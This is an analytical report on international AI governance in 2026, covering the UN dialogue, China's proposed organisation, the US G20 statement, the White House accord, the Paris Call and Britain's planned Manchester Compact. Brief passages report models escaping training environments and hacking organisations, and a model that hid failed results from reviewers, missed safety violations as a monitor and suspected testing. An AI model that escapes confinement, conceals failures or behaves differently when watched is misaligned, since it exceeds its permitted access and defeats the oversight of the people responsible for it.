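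The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good event. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. No government can block the summary, and none has much reason to stay away. But the summary commits no government to anything, and governments can ignore it without having to explain why. Governments are due to meet again in New York in 2027 and then try to agree on some common priorities.

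On 23 November 2026, Guterres pushed for faster action, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can draw attention to the subject, but only member states can open negotiations. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the deadline.

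A majority of the General Assembly could start work on a framework without the United States, but as with military AI, the difficulty would come afterwards. Most companies that build frontier models are American, and a framework their government rejected would have little effect on them outside the markets of the countries that joined.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China says it aims to ensure that AI benefits every country. It supports the UN as the place to discuss rules, and it voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. The Chinese government also organises its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, in Shanghai every year. The conference is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting, and Huawei, Tesla and Amazon took part in 2025.

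Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference by proposing a global organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Li warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials call the body the World AI Cooperation Organization and say it would promote practical cooperation on AI, close the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. Representatives of more than thirty countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, heard the plan at a round table during the conference, but attending did not commit their countries to joining.

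The conference also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan. An analysis in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, treats the plan mainly as a sign of China's diplomatic strategy. China presents itself as the champion of multilateralism, in direct opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. Those controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China has a material interest in a norm that countries should share AI technology. That interest does not make the norm less attractive to countries with even fewer chips.

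According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, China treats AI as geopolitical infrastructure under state control, while the United States treats it as an economic engine and a pillar of national security, built by private companies and shared among allies. Neither approach starts from the risk of losing control of a frontier model, which was the subject of the Bletchley summit.

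In Morse and Keohane's terms, a Shanghai-based organisation is competitive regime creation, even if China calls it a complement to the UN. Permanent staff, which the AI summits lack, can keep records and prepare drafts all year, and the host country usually has some influence over those staff.

Washington discouraged its allies from joining the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but Britain, Germany and France joined in 2015, partly because the bank had loans and contracts to offer. China could similarly attract members to an AI organisation by offering computing power, training and help using its open models, which are among the best available to download. This would rely more on material benefits than on convening power alone, and it would also attract states that want access to AI, whatever their views on safety.

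Judging by China's record elsewhere, a safety norm written by such a body in Shanghai would probably be broad and leave enforcement to each government. China endorsed the general statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' statement on risk thresholds in Seoul or the more specific documents on military AI.

### The American G20

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. Before the group's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called the argument "procedural rather than substantive". Washington was asking other countries not to create institutions that could write rules, rather than asking them to adopt American rules.

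The hosts were Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. They invited technology executives, including some from Nvidia, SpaceX, Meta and Google DeepMind, to address the ministers. Not all of the executives supported the hosts' position. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the governments to set up safety testing.

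On 2 September the ministers agreed on a joint statement that included the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the principles are that governments should fund basic research, help new discoveries reach the market and encourage adoption. They should use existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for what is really new. Kratsios gave the example of delivery drones, which needed new regulation because aviation law was written without them in mind.

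Lutnick said that all twenty countries had agreed. China had not publicly confirmed its agreement at the time of TechRadar's report. The United States had also announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa to G20 meetings during its presidency, so the host had some control over who attended even in a forum with fixed members.

### How convening can keep a norm from forming

Most of the hosts discussed so far wanted a new norm and had to persuade others to accept it. Consensus makes the task easier for a host who wants no norm. A G20 statement can include a sentence about international oversight only if every member agrees, so the United States can keep one out on its own. Holding the presidency adds to this advantage because the host sets the subject. In Chapel Hill the subject was innovation, so a minister who wanted to discuss loss of control first had to change the subject.

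The Carolina principles also promote the norm that governments should regulate AI through existing law unless they can show a need for something new. If this norm spreads, governments that propose an AI regulator will have to justify themselves, while those that do nothing will not, which would be a real change by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. Stan points out that national governments can cite G20 language when they act at home, although the G20 cannot compel anyone.

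The statement seems unlikely to have much effect. The EU, as a G20 member, accepted a preference for existing rules when its own AI Act was already in force, and it gave no sign of repealing the act. The exception for new problems is also wide. A government could argue that an AI system able to break into computer networks by itself is at least as new a problem as a delivery drone. And the principles, as IANS describes them, do not forbid oversight bodies, which the White House official had wanted to discourage.

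Governments could still meet elsewhere after the statement. Canada had signalled before Chapel Hill that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. It accepted the American text, and ten weeks later it signed one in Paris that put much more emphasis on safety. This is regime shifting on a small scale, because the American presidency kept the G20 quiet for a year but governments that wanted a norm on frontier safety could still promote it elsewhere. The leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026 is Washington's last chance to add to the text before Britain takes over the presidency with its own plan for an AI agreement, the Manchester Compact.

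### The White House accord

The Trump administration did not object to all oversight of AI. On 29 September 2026, four weeks after Chapel Hill, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name matches an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

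Under a voluntary accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to check on 1 January 2027 whether each company has an auditor, which is much easier than checking most of the promises in the summit declarations.

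Washington could get these promises without inviting another government because the companies are American. The Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend a model that June, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes the administration's system for reviewing models before release as only nominally voluntary. Companies may feel obliged to accept an invitation from a government with such powers. The accord is therefore poor evidence of what convening can achieve without compulsion, though it may have more effect than purely voluntary texts.

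In both the accord and the Chapel Hill statement, the United States kept control of decisions about American companies. Trump made the same point more bluntly at the UN General Assembly that September, when he said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", as reported in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Countries without frontier companies therefore rely mainly on American supervision to protect them from accidents in American laboratories, and they have no say in how strict it is. For that reason, Guterres's supporters could accept every part of the accord and still want an international framework.

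### Trump and Xi

The two critical states, the United States and China, can also deal with each other directly, as Obama and Xi did on climate in 2014. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi came to Washington in September on his first state visit to the United States since 2015. The May meeting promoted what both sides called "strategic stability". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, says the meeting also helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

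Dylan Welch's article for the German Marshall Fund, published in the week of the September summit, advised readers to expect little on AI. The two governments had different priorities, and their recent talks had mostly been frustrating. Trump had rejected calls to slow frontier development and had written online, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Welch thought the leaders could still set up communication channels for use when the risks became harder to ignore.

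Incidents that summer involving American and Chinese AI models had given the United States and China a shared problem to discuss. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and from Moonshot, a Chinese company, later went beyond the limits of their tests.

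Whatever Trump and Xi agreed on AI in September, their countries did not join the same wider agreement that autumn, and neither signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was similarly pessimistic about the meetings before the visit. When France hosted the 2015 climate talks, the two critical states had already agreed on a formula, an advantage that no host of an AI meeting has yet had.

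### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty people on 9 November 2026, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting followed one between government leaders and heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the leaders of eight other governments took part, along with the US treasury secretary, the UN, the OECD, seven AI companies and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

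The meeting agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four research and civil society groups. The declaration was open to further endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The nine states are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting. The three additional states may have signed overnight, or the second list may show participants rather than signatories.

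Even the text was not quite settled. The Canadian version calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the French and Dutch versions add "verification". The difference may be a small correction, but an accidental omission would be surprising because Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would need verification before they could agree to a pause.

France had changed its position on severe AI risk. The joint statement at its 2025 summit had hardly mentioned such risk, and still did not win American or British support. The Paris Call names dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the risk of losing control of a model. The summer's incidents are a more likely reason for the change than any new French diplomatic method.

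| Subject | What the signatories promise | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models, and published results in a standard format | Covers only findings that are not sensitive |
| Safety standards | "Strict compliance" under the oversight of national authorities | Each country's authorities choose the standards |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
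| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to stop models, including during training and internal use | No agreed point at which they must use them |
| Incidents | Faster sharing of warnings between companies and governments | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels | Applies to concerns about systemic risks |

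The part on shutdown is more concrete than anything in the earlier summit declarations, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. But it is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it calls for an off switch without stating when a company should use it. It does not restore the promises to pause that several companies loosened earlier in 2026.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a similar criticism from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, that the declaration lacks teeth, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration also has no deadlines. SaferAI, the nonprofit that had given the companies' safety frameworks low scores, signed it anyway. Groups that want binding rules can reasonably disagree about whether to endorse a weak text and ask for more, or withhold support until it improves.

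Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the Élysée does not name China among the participants. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris document and the White House accord of six weeks earlier. Google and Meta signed only the accord, as did Nvidia and SpaceX, which do not appear on the Paris lists.

### Four texts in ten weeks

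The Paris Call was the fourth text on governing AI that governments or companies had accepted since the start of September. Another was Finland's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September, which leaders from more than twenty countries supported, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

| Text | Convener | Who accepted it | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
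| Chapel Hill statement, 2 September | United States | G20 ministers | Apply existing rules before writing new ones |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Finland | Leaders from more than twenty countries | Human control and mandatory checks before release |
| White House accord, 29 September | United States | Six companies | Safety teams and outside auditors |
| Paris Call, 9 November | France | Six states and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation, incident warnings and shutdown mechanisms |

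With so many forums, governments may choose the weakest statement on offer. Suppose ten governments consider a statement that requires AI models to be tested before release. Six would sign it, but three of those mainly want to show voters that they have done something. If another host first offers a statement without the testing requirement, those three can sign that one instead, and the stricter statement gets only three signatures. But the four governments that would have refused the stricter statement may sign the milder one, and would then at least have accepted that AI needs rules. Whether the milder statement does more harm than good depends on which governments are in each group and which statement comes first.

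The events of that autumn offer some support for both possibilities. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Britain had not signed the Finnish call, and Le Monde Informatique reported that France had not either. Seven weeks later France offered a declaration without mandatory checks, and Britain took part in the meeting. But Finland signed both texts, so the milder one did not lead it to give up the stricter one. Nobody can tell how many governments declined the Finnish call because they expected an easier one.

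Having many forums also makes it easier for the most powerful participants to answer criticism. When campaigners ask why Google did not sign in Paris, it can point to the promises it made at the White House. China can cite its support for the UN when asked why it avoids more specific texts, and the United States can cite the accord when it votes against the UN panel. If there were only one forum, each would have to explain its absence.

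A small government whose foreign ministry has one official for technology cannot follow meetings in Geneva, Shanghai, New York, Chapel Hill and Paris in the same half-year, let alone influence the drafts at all of them. Large countries can, so a system of many meetings tends to favour the states that already have the most influence. The UN Dialogue was meant to help by giving every state a single place to speak, but it produces no text for them to shape.

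The best argument for having several conveners is that any one host can fail or change its mind. If frontier safety had depended on the AI summits alone, it would have lost its only forum in Paris in 2025. If it had depended on the G20, the American presidency would have shut it out for a year. Conveners have also tried different methods, such as a panel of scientists, a pledge by governments and a deadline for auditors, and nobody knows which will work for a technology that changes this quickly.

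A text from one forum can also draw on texts from others. The Paris Call cites as its foundations the Seoul companies' commitments, the Finnish call, the G7's work and a Security Council meeting on AI of 23 September. It does not mention the Chapel Hill statement or the White House accord. The governments that want a safety norm are therefore building on one another's work, separately from the American texts.

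Climate diplomacy also had many forums before 2015, including the Greenland Dialogue and talks between the United States and China, but governments brought the results back to the UN climate convention, which nearly every state had joined. AI has no equivalent yet. The UN would be the obvious candidate, but the United States rejects it, and the priorities of the G20 and the AI summits change with their hosts. If the American auditors prove useful in 2027, other governments can copy the idea, but no forum is responsible for comparing it with what was tried in Paris or Geneva.

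## Britain's plan for an AI agreement at the G20 in 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, wants to use the presidency to negotiate an international agreement on AI safety. He calls it the Manchester Compact and hopes that G20 leaders will sign it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027.

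Burnham announced the plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September and made an unusually direct claim to convening power. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on the speech, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" and said it could bring people together in a divided world. He listed its ties to the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil, its seat on the Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and a Pacific trade pact. These connections give other governments reason to take a British invitation seriously, but they do not let Britain compel anyone.

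Burnham was fairly new to the subject of AI. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. He admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to the Greek news site ENIKOS (2026), which summarised a POLITICO report from early December. By then, controlling AI had become the main goal of the British presidency, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

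### The four principles

In September Burnham had spoken only of common principles and standards that would give governments "transparency and access", as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported in Danish. He set out four principles on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. The government's own text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists them as "guardrails":

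- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The text sets no limit on what developers may build and no penalty for breaking a principle. More detail is promised before the Miami summit, when the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is due to publish proposals for international standards. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

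### A warning from the government's own institute

Burnham based his case on a four-page letter dated 29 November from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from two companies as evidence. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As AI does more of this work, progress could speed up and become harder for people to follow.

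The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to doubt one proposed remedy, which is to have AI systems check each other's work. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, and this rose to 51 percent when it could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning behind its actions. In 85 percent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside the tests.

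The letter also creates a difficulty for the first principle. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. If they are right, no developer can currently promise that AI will do what people want. The principle could then mean that developers should not build systems they cannot control, which would be a severe restriction, or it could be only a goal for research. Governments that would never accept the restriction could still agree to the goal, so the compact's effect depends heavily on which meaning the negotiators write down.

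In 2023, Britain also published an expert analysis before negotiations, issuing a discussion paper a week before the Bletchley summit. The evidence is much stronger this time because the institute has tested the models itself. But the institute is part of the British government, so other countries may treat its findings as a British position. They have less reason to treat the International AI Safety Report that way, because it has advisers from many governments.

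### What the presidency gives Britain

Each G20 leader appoints a personal envoy, known as a sherpa, to prepare the summit. The sherpas meet several times during the year, while ministers for finance, technology and other subjects meet separately. The presidency chairs these meetings, chooses the priorities, invites guest countries and international organisations, and writes the first draft of the leaders' declaration. Because the G20 has no permanent secretariat, British officials will also do the work between meetings. They can ask each sherpa in private what their leader would accept. Tallberg considers this kind of information the source of a chair's influence.

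Britain has no such control in Miami, where the United States still presides. It can circulate the institute's standards there, but the American hosts decide how much time, if any, leaders spend on them. The prospects are better after Manchester because South Korea, which co-hosted the second AI safety summit, takes the presidency in 2028, and successive presidencies normally work together.

Any member can keep a sentence out of the declaration, but hosts have occasionally found ways around an objection. In 2017, after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the Hamburg leaders' declaration recorded the American decision in one paragraph and the other members' support for the Agreement in the next. In November 2025, South Africa issued a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States boycotted the summit and opposed any text agreed in its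 absence.

Either method would let Britain publish a strict text over an American or Chinese objection. But in 2017 the other members already had a climate treaty they could keep implementing. A compact on frontier AI would have no such treaty to support it, and would lack a critical state if the United States stayed out.

### What G20 members had already accepted

At Chapel Hill in September 2026, G20 ministers backed principles that favour existing regulators and rules on "demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). TechRepublic reported that all the members agreed, including China and Russia. Britain is also a member, so its negotiators will have to persuade the group to move away from principles their own government accepted.

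The preference for demonstrated harms is the main obstacle. Britain can cite some, such as the hacking of another company by OpenAI models in July and the cyberattack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline in late November. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attackers had used AI tools. But there is no known case of AI improving itself beyond human control, and governments that wait for one may be unable to do much about it by then.

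An older G20 text is more helpful. Under Japan's presidency in June 2019, ministers adopted non-binding AI principles based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States accepted them during Trump's first term, and so did China.

| British principle | Nearest passage in the 2019 principles | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Safeguards that leave room for human decisions, where appropriate | What a developer must do if it cannot guarantee control |
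| Openness about risks and incidents | Transparency and responsible disclosure | Which incidents count, who receives the reports and how quickly |
| Independent checks | None; developers are accountable, but without outside checks | Who chooses the experts, and whether they see models before release |
| AI for good | Inclusive growth and well-being | Whether keeping AI from bad actors restricts models that anyone can download |

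Three of the four principles therefore repeat, in more urgent language, what every member accepted seven years earlier. A compact that restated those three would be easy to sign and would change little. Independent checks and a firm duty to report incidents would be new. If either remains in the final compact with a deadline and a named recipient, the summit will have added to the 2019 text.

The fourth principle could divide the members differently. Chinese open models are gaining ground with American businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). A developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published. China might therefore see strict wording on bad actors as aimed at its companies, and poorer countries that rely on free models might agree.

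### Gordon Brown's summit in 2009

Burnham's plan is modelled on the last G20 summit that a British prime minister chaired, according to ENIKOS's summary of POLITICO. Gordon Brown hosted that summit in London on 2 April 2009, during a financial crisis. G20 leaders had held their first summit in Washington the previous November, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

In London the leaders announced a package worth $1.1 trillion. It included $500 billion in extra lending capacity for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), $250 billion in the reserve assets that the IMF issues to its members, $250 billion to support trade and at least $100 billion in extra lending by development banks. Japan and the EU had already promised the IMF about $100 billion each, so some of the money was not new. The leaders also agreed to extend regulation to large hedge funds, act against tax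 havens and turn a small forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which included every G20 member.

Brown visited other leaders to prepare for the summit, but he did not settle every dispute himself. Nicolas Sarkozy of France wanted the declaration to endorse a list of tax havens, and Hu Jintao of China resisted. Press accounts credit Barack Obama with the compromise, in which the leaders would only "note" that the OECD had published a list.

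Governments had a pressing reason to agree. World trade shrank by about 12 percent in 2009, so even countries with sound banks lost exports and jobs. Governments also gained from acting together. If a government spends an extra $10 billion to revive its economy and its citizens use $3 billion of that to buy imports, the $3 billion supports jobs abroad. If its trading partners spend more too, some of their spending goes to its exports. Each government therefore wanted the others to spend more as well.

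Governments have weaker reasons to cooperate on AI than they had on the financial crisis in 2009. The United States and Britain, whose banks had done most to spread that crisis, were among the countries it hurt most, and neither could hope to profit from letting it continue. With AI, governments face something closer to the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, but each also expects a large gain from leading.

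The London leaders also had existing organisations to carry out their decisions. They could give money to the IMF and ask committees of regulators to write stricter rules for banks. No international body has comparable authority over frontier AI. The London summit's results also depended partly on money, so they can't be attributed to convening power alone.

Cyberattacks may make the comparison somewhat closer by November 2027. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Attacks hurt countries that build no AI, just as the fall in trade hurt countries with sound banks. They are a good reason to share warnings and repair software, but a weaker reason to slow the development of new models, since a government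 under attack may want the most capable AI for its own defence.

### Two countries that build most frontier AI

A more basic objection is that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so the G20's other members could agree on all four principles without changing how the most powerful models are built. ENIKOS describes Britain as caught between American reservations and Chinese ambitions, with its own government also divided.

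The other members have some material influence. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Japan supplies essential materials, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors use. The EU, India and Brazil are large markets. But threatening to withhold chipmaking machines would be coercion, and Britain has little leverage of this kind. As convener, it would contribute by finding terms that Washington and Beijing both prefer to no agreement.

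Trump's public statements suggest he is unlikely to accept such terms. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration also sees commercial reasons to discourage other countries from adopting strict rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the success of Chinese models had made it more urgent for the administration to keep the world within the American "tech ecosystem".

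American practice is less hostile to guardrails than those statements suggest. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord, for example, resemble the independent experts in Burnham's third principle. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (2026) that the United States often ends up addressing the same concerns as Europe, but through state laws and court cases. The administration is also divided over AI policy, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), a report from the week of the Chapel Hill meeting.

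Washington mainly objects to institutions run by others. It might therefore accept a compact under which each country arranges independent checks on its own developers, because the auditors hired under the White House accord would meet that requirement. China could presumably accept the same wording, since it would leave Chinese companies under Chinese supervision. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text in February 2026, so they could both sign an agreement if its terms were loose enough.

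Countries without frontier developers would gain less from this, since they would still depend on American and Chinese supervision. A requirement to publish the auditors' findings, or to let a second country's institute repeat some of the tests, would make the checks more useful to other countries but harder for the United States and China to accept.

### Should Britain pass a law first?

Britain has no general AI law. The business magazine Raconteur points out that the institute's guidance is not binding. Labour, Burnham's party, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not done so. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*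 (2026).

Members of Parliament had pressed the government on this before he announced the compact. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what rules required developers to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

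One argument for legislating first is that Britain would set an example. It wants every G20 member to accept prompt incident reports and independent checks, and it could already require both from developers that operate in Britain. California, New York and the EU have rules on reporting. The cyber security bill now before Parliament would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty would fall on the victims of attacks, not on the developer of a model that escapes its test environment. A British law would also give negotiators a text to work from, with definitions already tried in practice.

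Supporters of waiting can reply that a British law would bind few frontier developers, and that most of them could move their testing elsewhere. If Parliament had just set detailed duties in law, American officials might also see the compact as an attempt to spread British regulation, and British negotiators would find it harder to compromise on anything the law covered. And passing a bill could easily take most of 2027.

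Earlier cases give only limited guidance. Britain had no AI law in 2023 and still persuaded the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, so a host does not need a law to get others to attend or endorse a general statement. But Britain and Canada had decided to close their coal power stations before they asked others to promise the same. The compact lies between these cases. Britain's lack of a law will matter little if the compact only describes good conduct, but if it asks governments to impose duties on companies, other members can reasonably ask why Britain has not done so.

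Britain has also faced questions about its closeness to the companies. In her letter, Onwurah wrote that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Britain has good reason to avoid such disputes if it wants developers to accept independent checks.

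The institute is the best answer to doubts about Britain as a host. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model before its wider use, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued in July that the institute gives Britain a standing in AI governance "that capital cannot buy". Other governments may care more about what Britain can teach them than about its laws. But the institute still needs companies' consent to access their models, and governments usually change that by passing a law.

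### Eleven months to Manchester

Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. The change Anthropic reported in its own research took only six months, so a text that negotiators draft in spring may be out of date by the time leaders sign it. The 2009 summit came less than five months after the one in Washington, and banking rules were not changing while officials wrote about them.

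According to ENIKOS, Britain's first aim in the G20 is agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. That is a sensible place to start. Raconteur notes that safety institutes use different methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes lack common standards. If one set of tests satisfied several governments, the companies would save effort and the governments could compare results. Officials could agree on much of this before the G20 summit, perhaps using the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to bring in countries outside the G20.

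If the full G20 will not agree, Britain could form a coalition of willing members to adopt the same standards, much as the coal alliance did for its pledge. Britain would then have to explain why it did not sign Finland's call for mandatory checks. The coalition could share test results and warnings without Washington's approval, as long as the companies kept cooperating, but it could not make an American or Chinese developer stop work on a model that failed the tests.

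## Host's skill, great-power interests or crisis: which best explains the results

Three explanations are common for why some meetings produce rules and others do not. The first is the host's skill. The second is that agreed texts follow the interests of the strongest states, and that hosts call meetings when an agreement is already near. The third is that governments accept new rules only after a disaster.

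If the host's skill matters most, changing the host should change the result even when governments want the same things as before. If great-power interests matter most, even an excellent host should fail when the strongest states disagree. If disasters matter most, demanding texts should come soon after them and rarely at other times.

### The cases compared

In the table, "both" means the United States and China. Hosts rarely publish a draft's history, so the drafters of the AI texts are partly inferred from who circulated them.

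| Case and convener | Critical states | Subject | Who drafted | Follow-up body | Text agreed | Known change in conduct | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009: Denmark | Both present | Broad | Danish prime minister's office, then leaders | UN climate convention | Accord noted, not adopted | Most large emitters registered targets | Skill and interests |
| Cancún 2010: Mexico | Both present | Broad | Open groups, then Mexico | UN climate convention | Adopted over one objection | Governments set up a climate fund | Skill |
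| Paris 2015: France | Both present | Broad | Pairs of ministers, officials, France | UN climate convention | Treaty | Regular national targets; effect on emissions unclear | Interests, with skill in the details |
| High Ambition Coalition 2015: Marshall Islands | United States joined late; China stayed out | Narrow | Members | UN climate convention | Main demands entered the Paris treaty | Inseparable from the treaty's | Undecided |
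| Coal alliance 2017: Britain, Canada | China and India outside | Narrow | Founders | The alliance | Voluntary pledge | None shown beyond members' own plans | Interests |
| Bletchley 2023: Britain | Both signed | Narrow | Britain, before the summit | Later hosts; scientific report | Declaration | Testing institutes, partly planned already | Undecided |
| Seoul 2024: Britain, South Korea | United States signed; China did not | Mostly safety | Hosts, using companies' practice | Network of institutes | Statements and company commitments | Nine more companies published frameworks | Skill |
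| REAIM 2023–26: Netherlands, South Korea, Spain | Both endorsed in 2023, neither in 2026 | Military AI | Hosts | UN talks | Three voluntary texts | Hard to trace | Interests |
| Paris 2025: France, India | China signed; United States refused | Broad | France | None | Statement, 58 states | None known on safety | Interests |
| UN panel and dialogue 2025: General Assembly | China in favour; United States later opposed | Broad | Member states | The panel | Resolution | Too early | None of the three |
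| New Delhi 2026: India | Both endorsed | Broad | India | None | Declaration, 90 states | None known on safety | Interests |
| Santa Marta 2026: Colombia, Netherlands | United States not invited | Fossil fuels | Little to draft | Coalition led by Ireland and Tuvalu | Plan for national roadmaps | None known; Colombia left | Interests |
| G20 in Chapel Hill 2026: United States | Both accepted | Innovation | United States | None | Statement favouring existing rules | None known | Interests |
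| Paris Call 2026: France | United States took part; neither signed | Severe AI risks | France | None | Voluntary, six states at first | Too early | Crisis, limited by interests |
| Antalya 2026: Türkiye, Australia | China, the EU and Saudi Arabia present | Broad | Australia | UN climate convention | Main text failed | None from the failed text | Undecided |

Great-power interests fit the most rows, but this explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, because one can always say that a text suited the United States if it signed and did not if it refused. Such a match proves little unless one knew beforehand what the United States wanted. Its position was clear before REAIM, since it had voted against a UN resolution on military AI three months before it declined to endorse the Spanish text. It was not clear before New Delhi. The head of the American delegation rejected global governance of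 AI in the same week that his government endorsed the declaration, and anyone who knew only his views would probably have predicted a refusal.

France convened three of these meetings, which allows a rough comparison. The United States and China had settled their main differences before the 2015 climate summit, and the summit produced a treaty. They had no such understanding on AI in February 2025, when the United States refused to sign, or in November 2026, when neither country signed. French diplomatic skill is unlikely to have declined enough in ten years to explain the difference. But different people ran the three meetings, and in 2025 France was also promoting its own AI industry.

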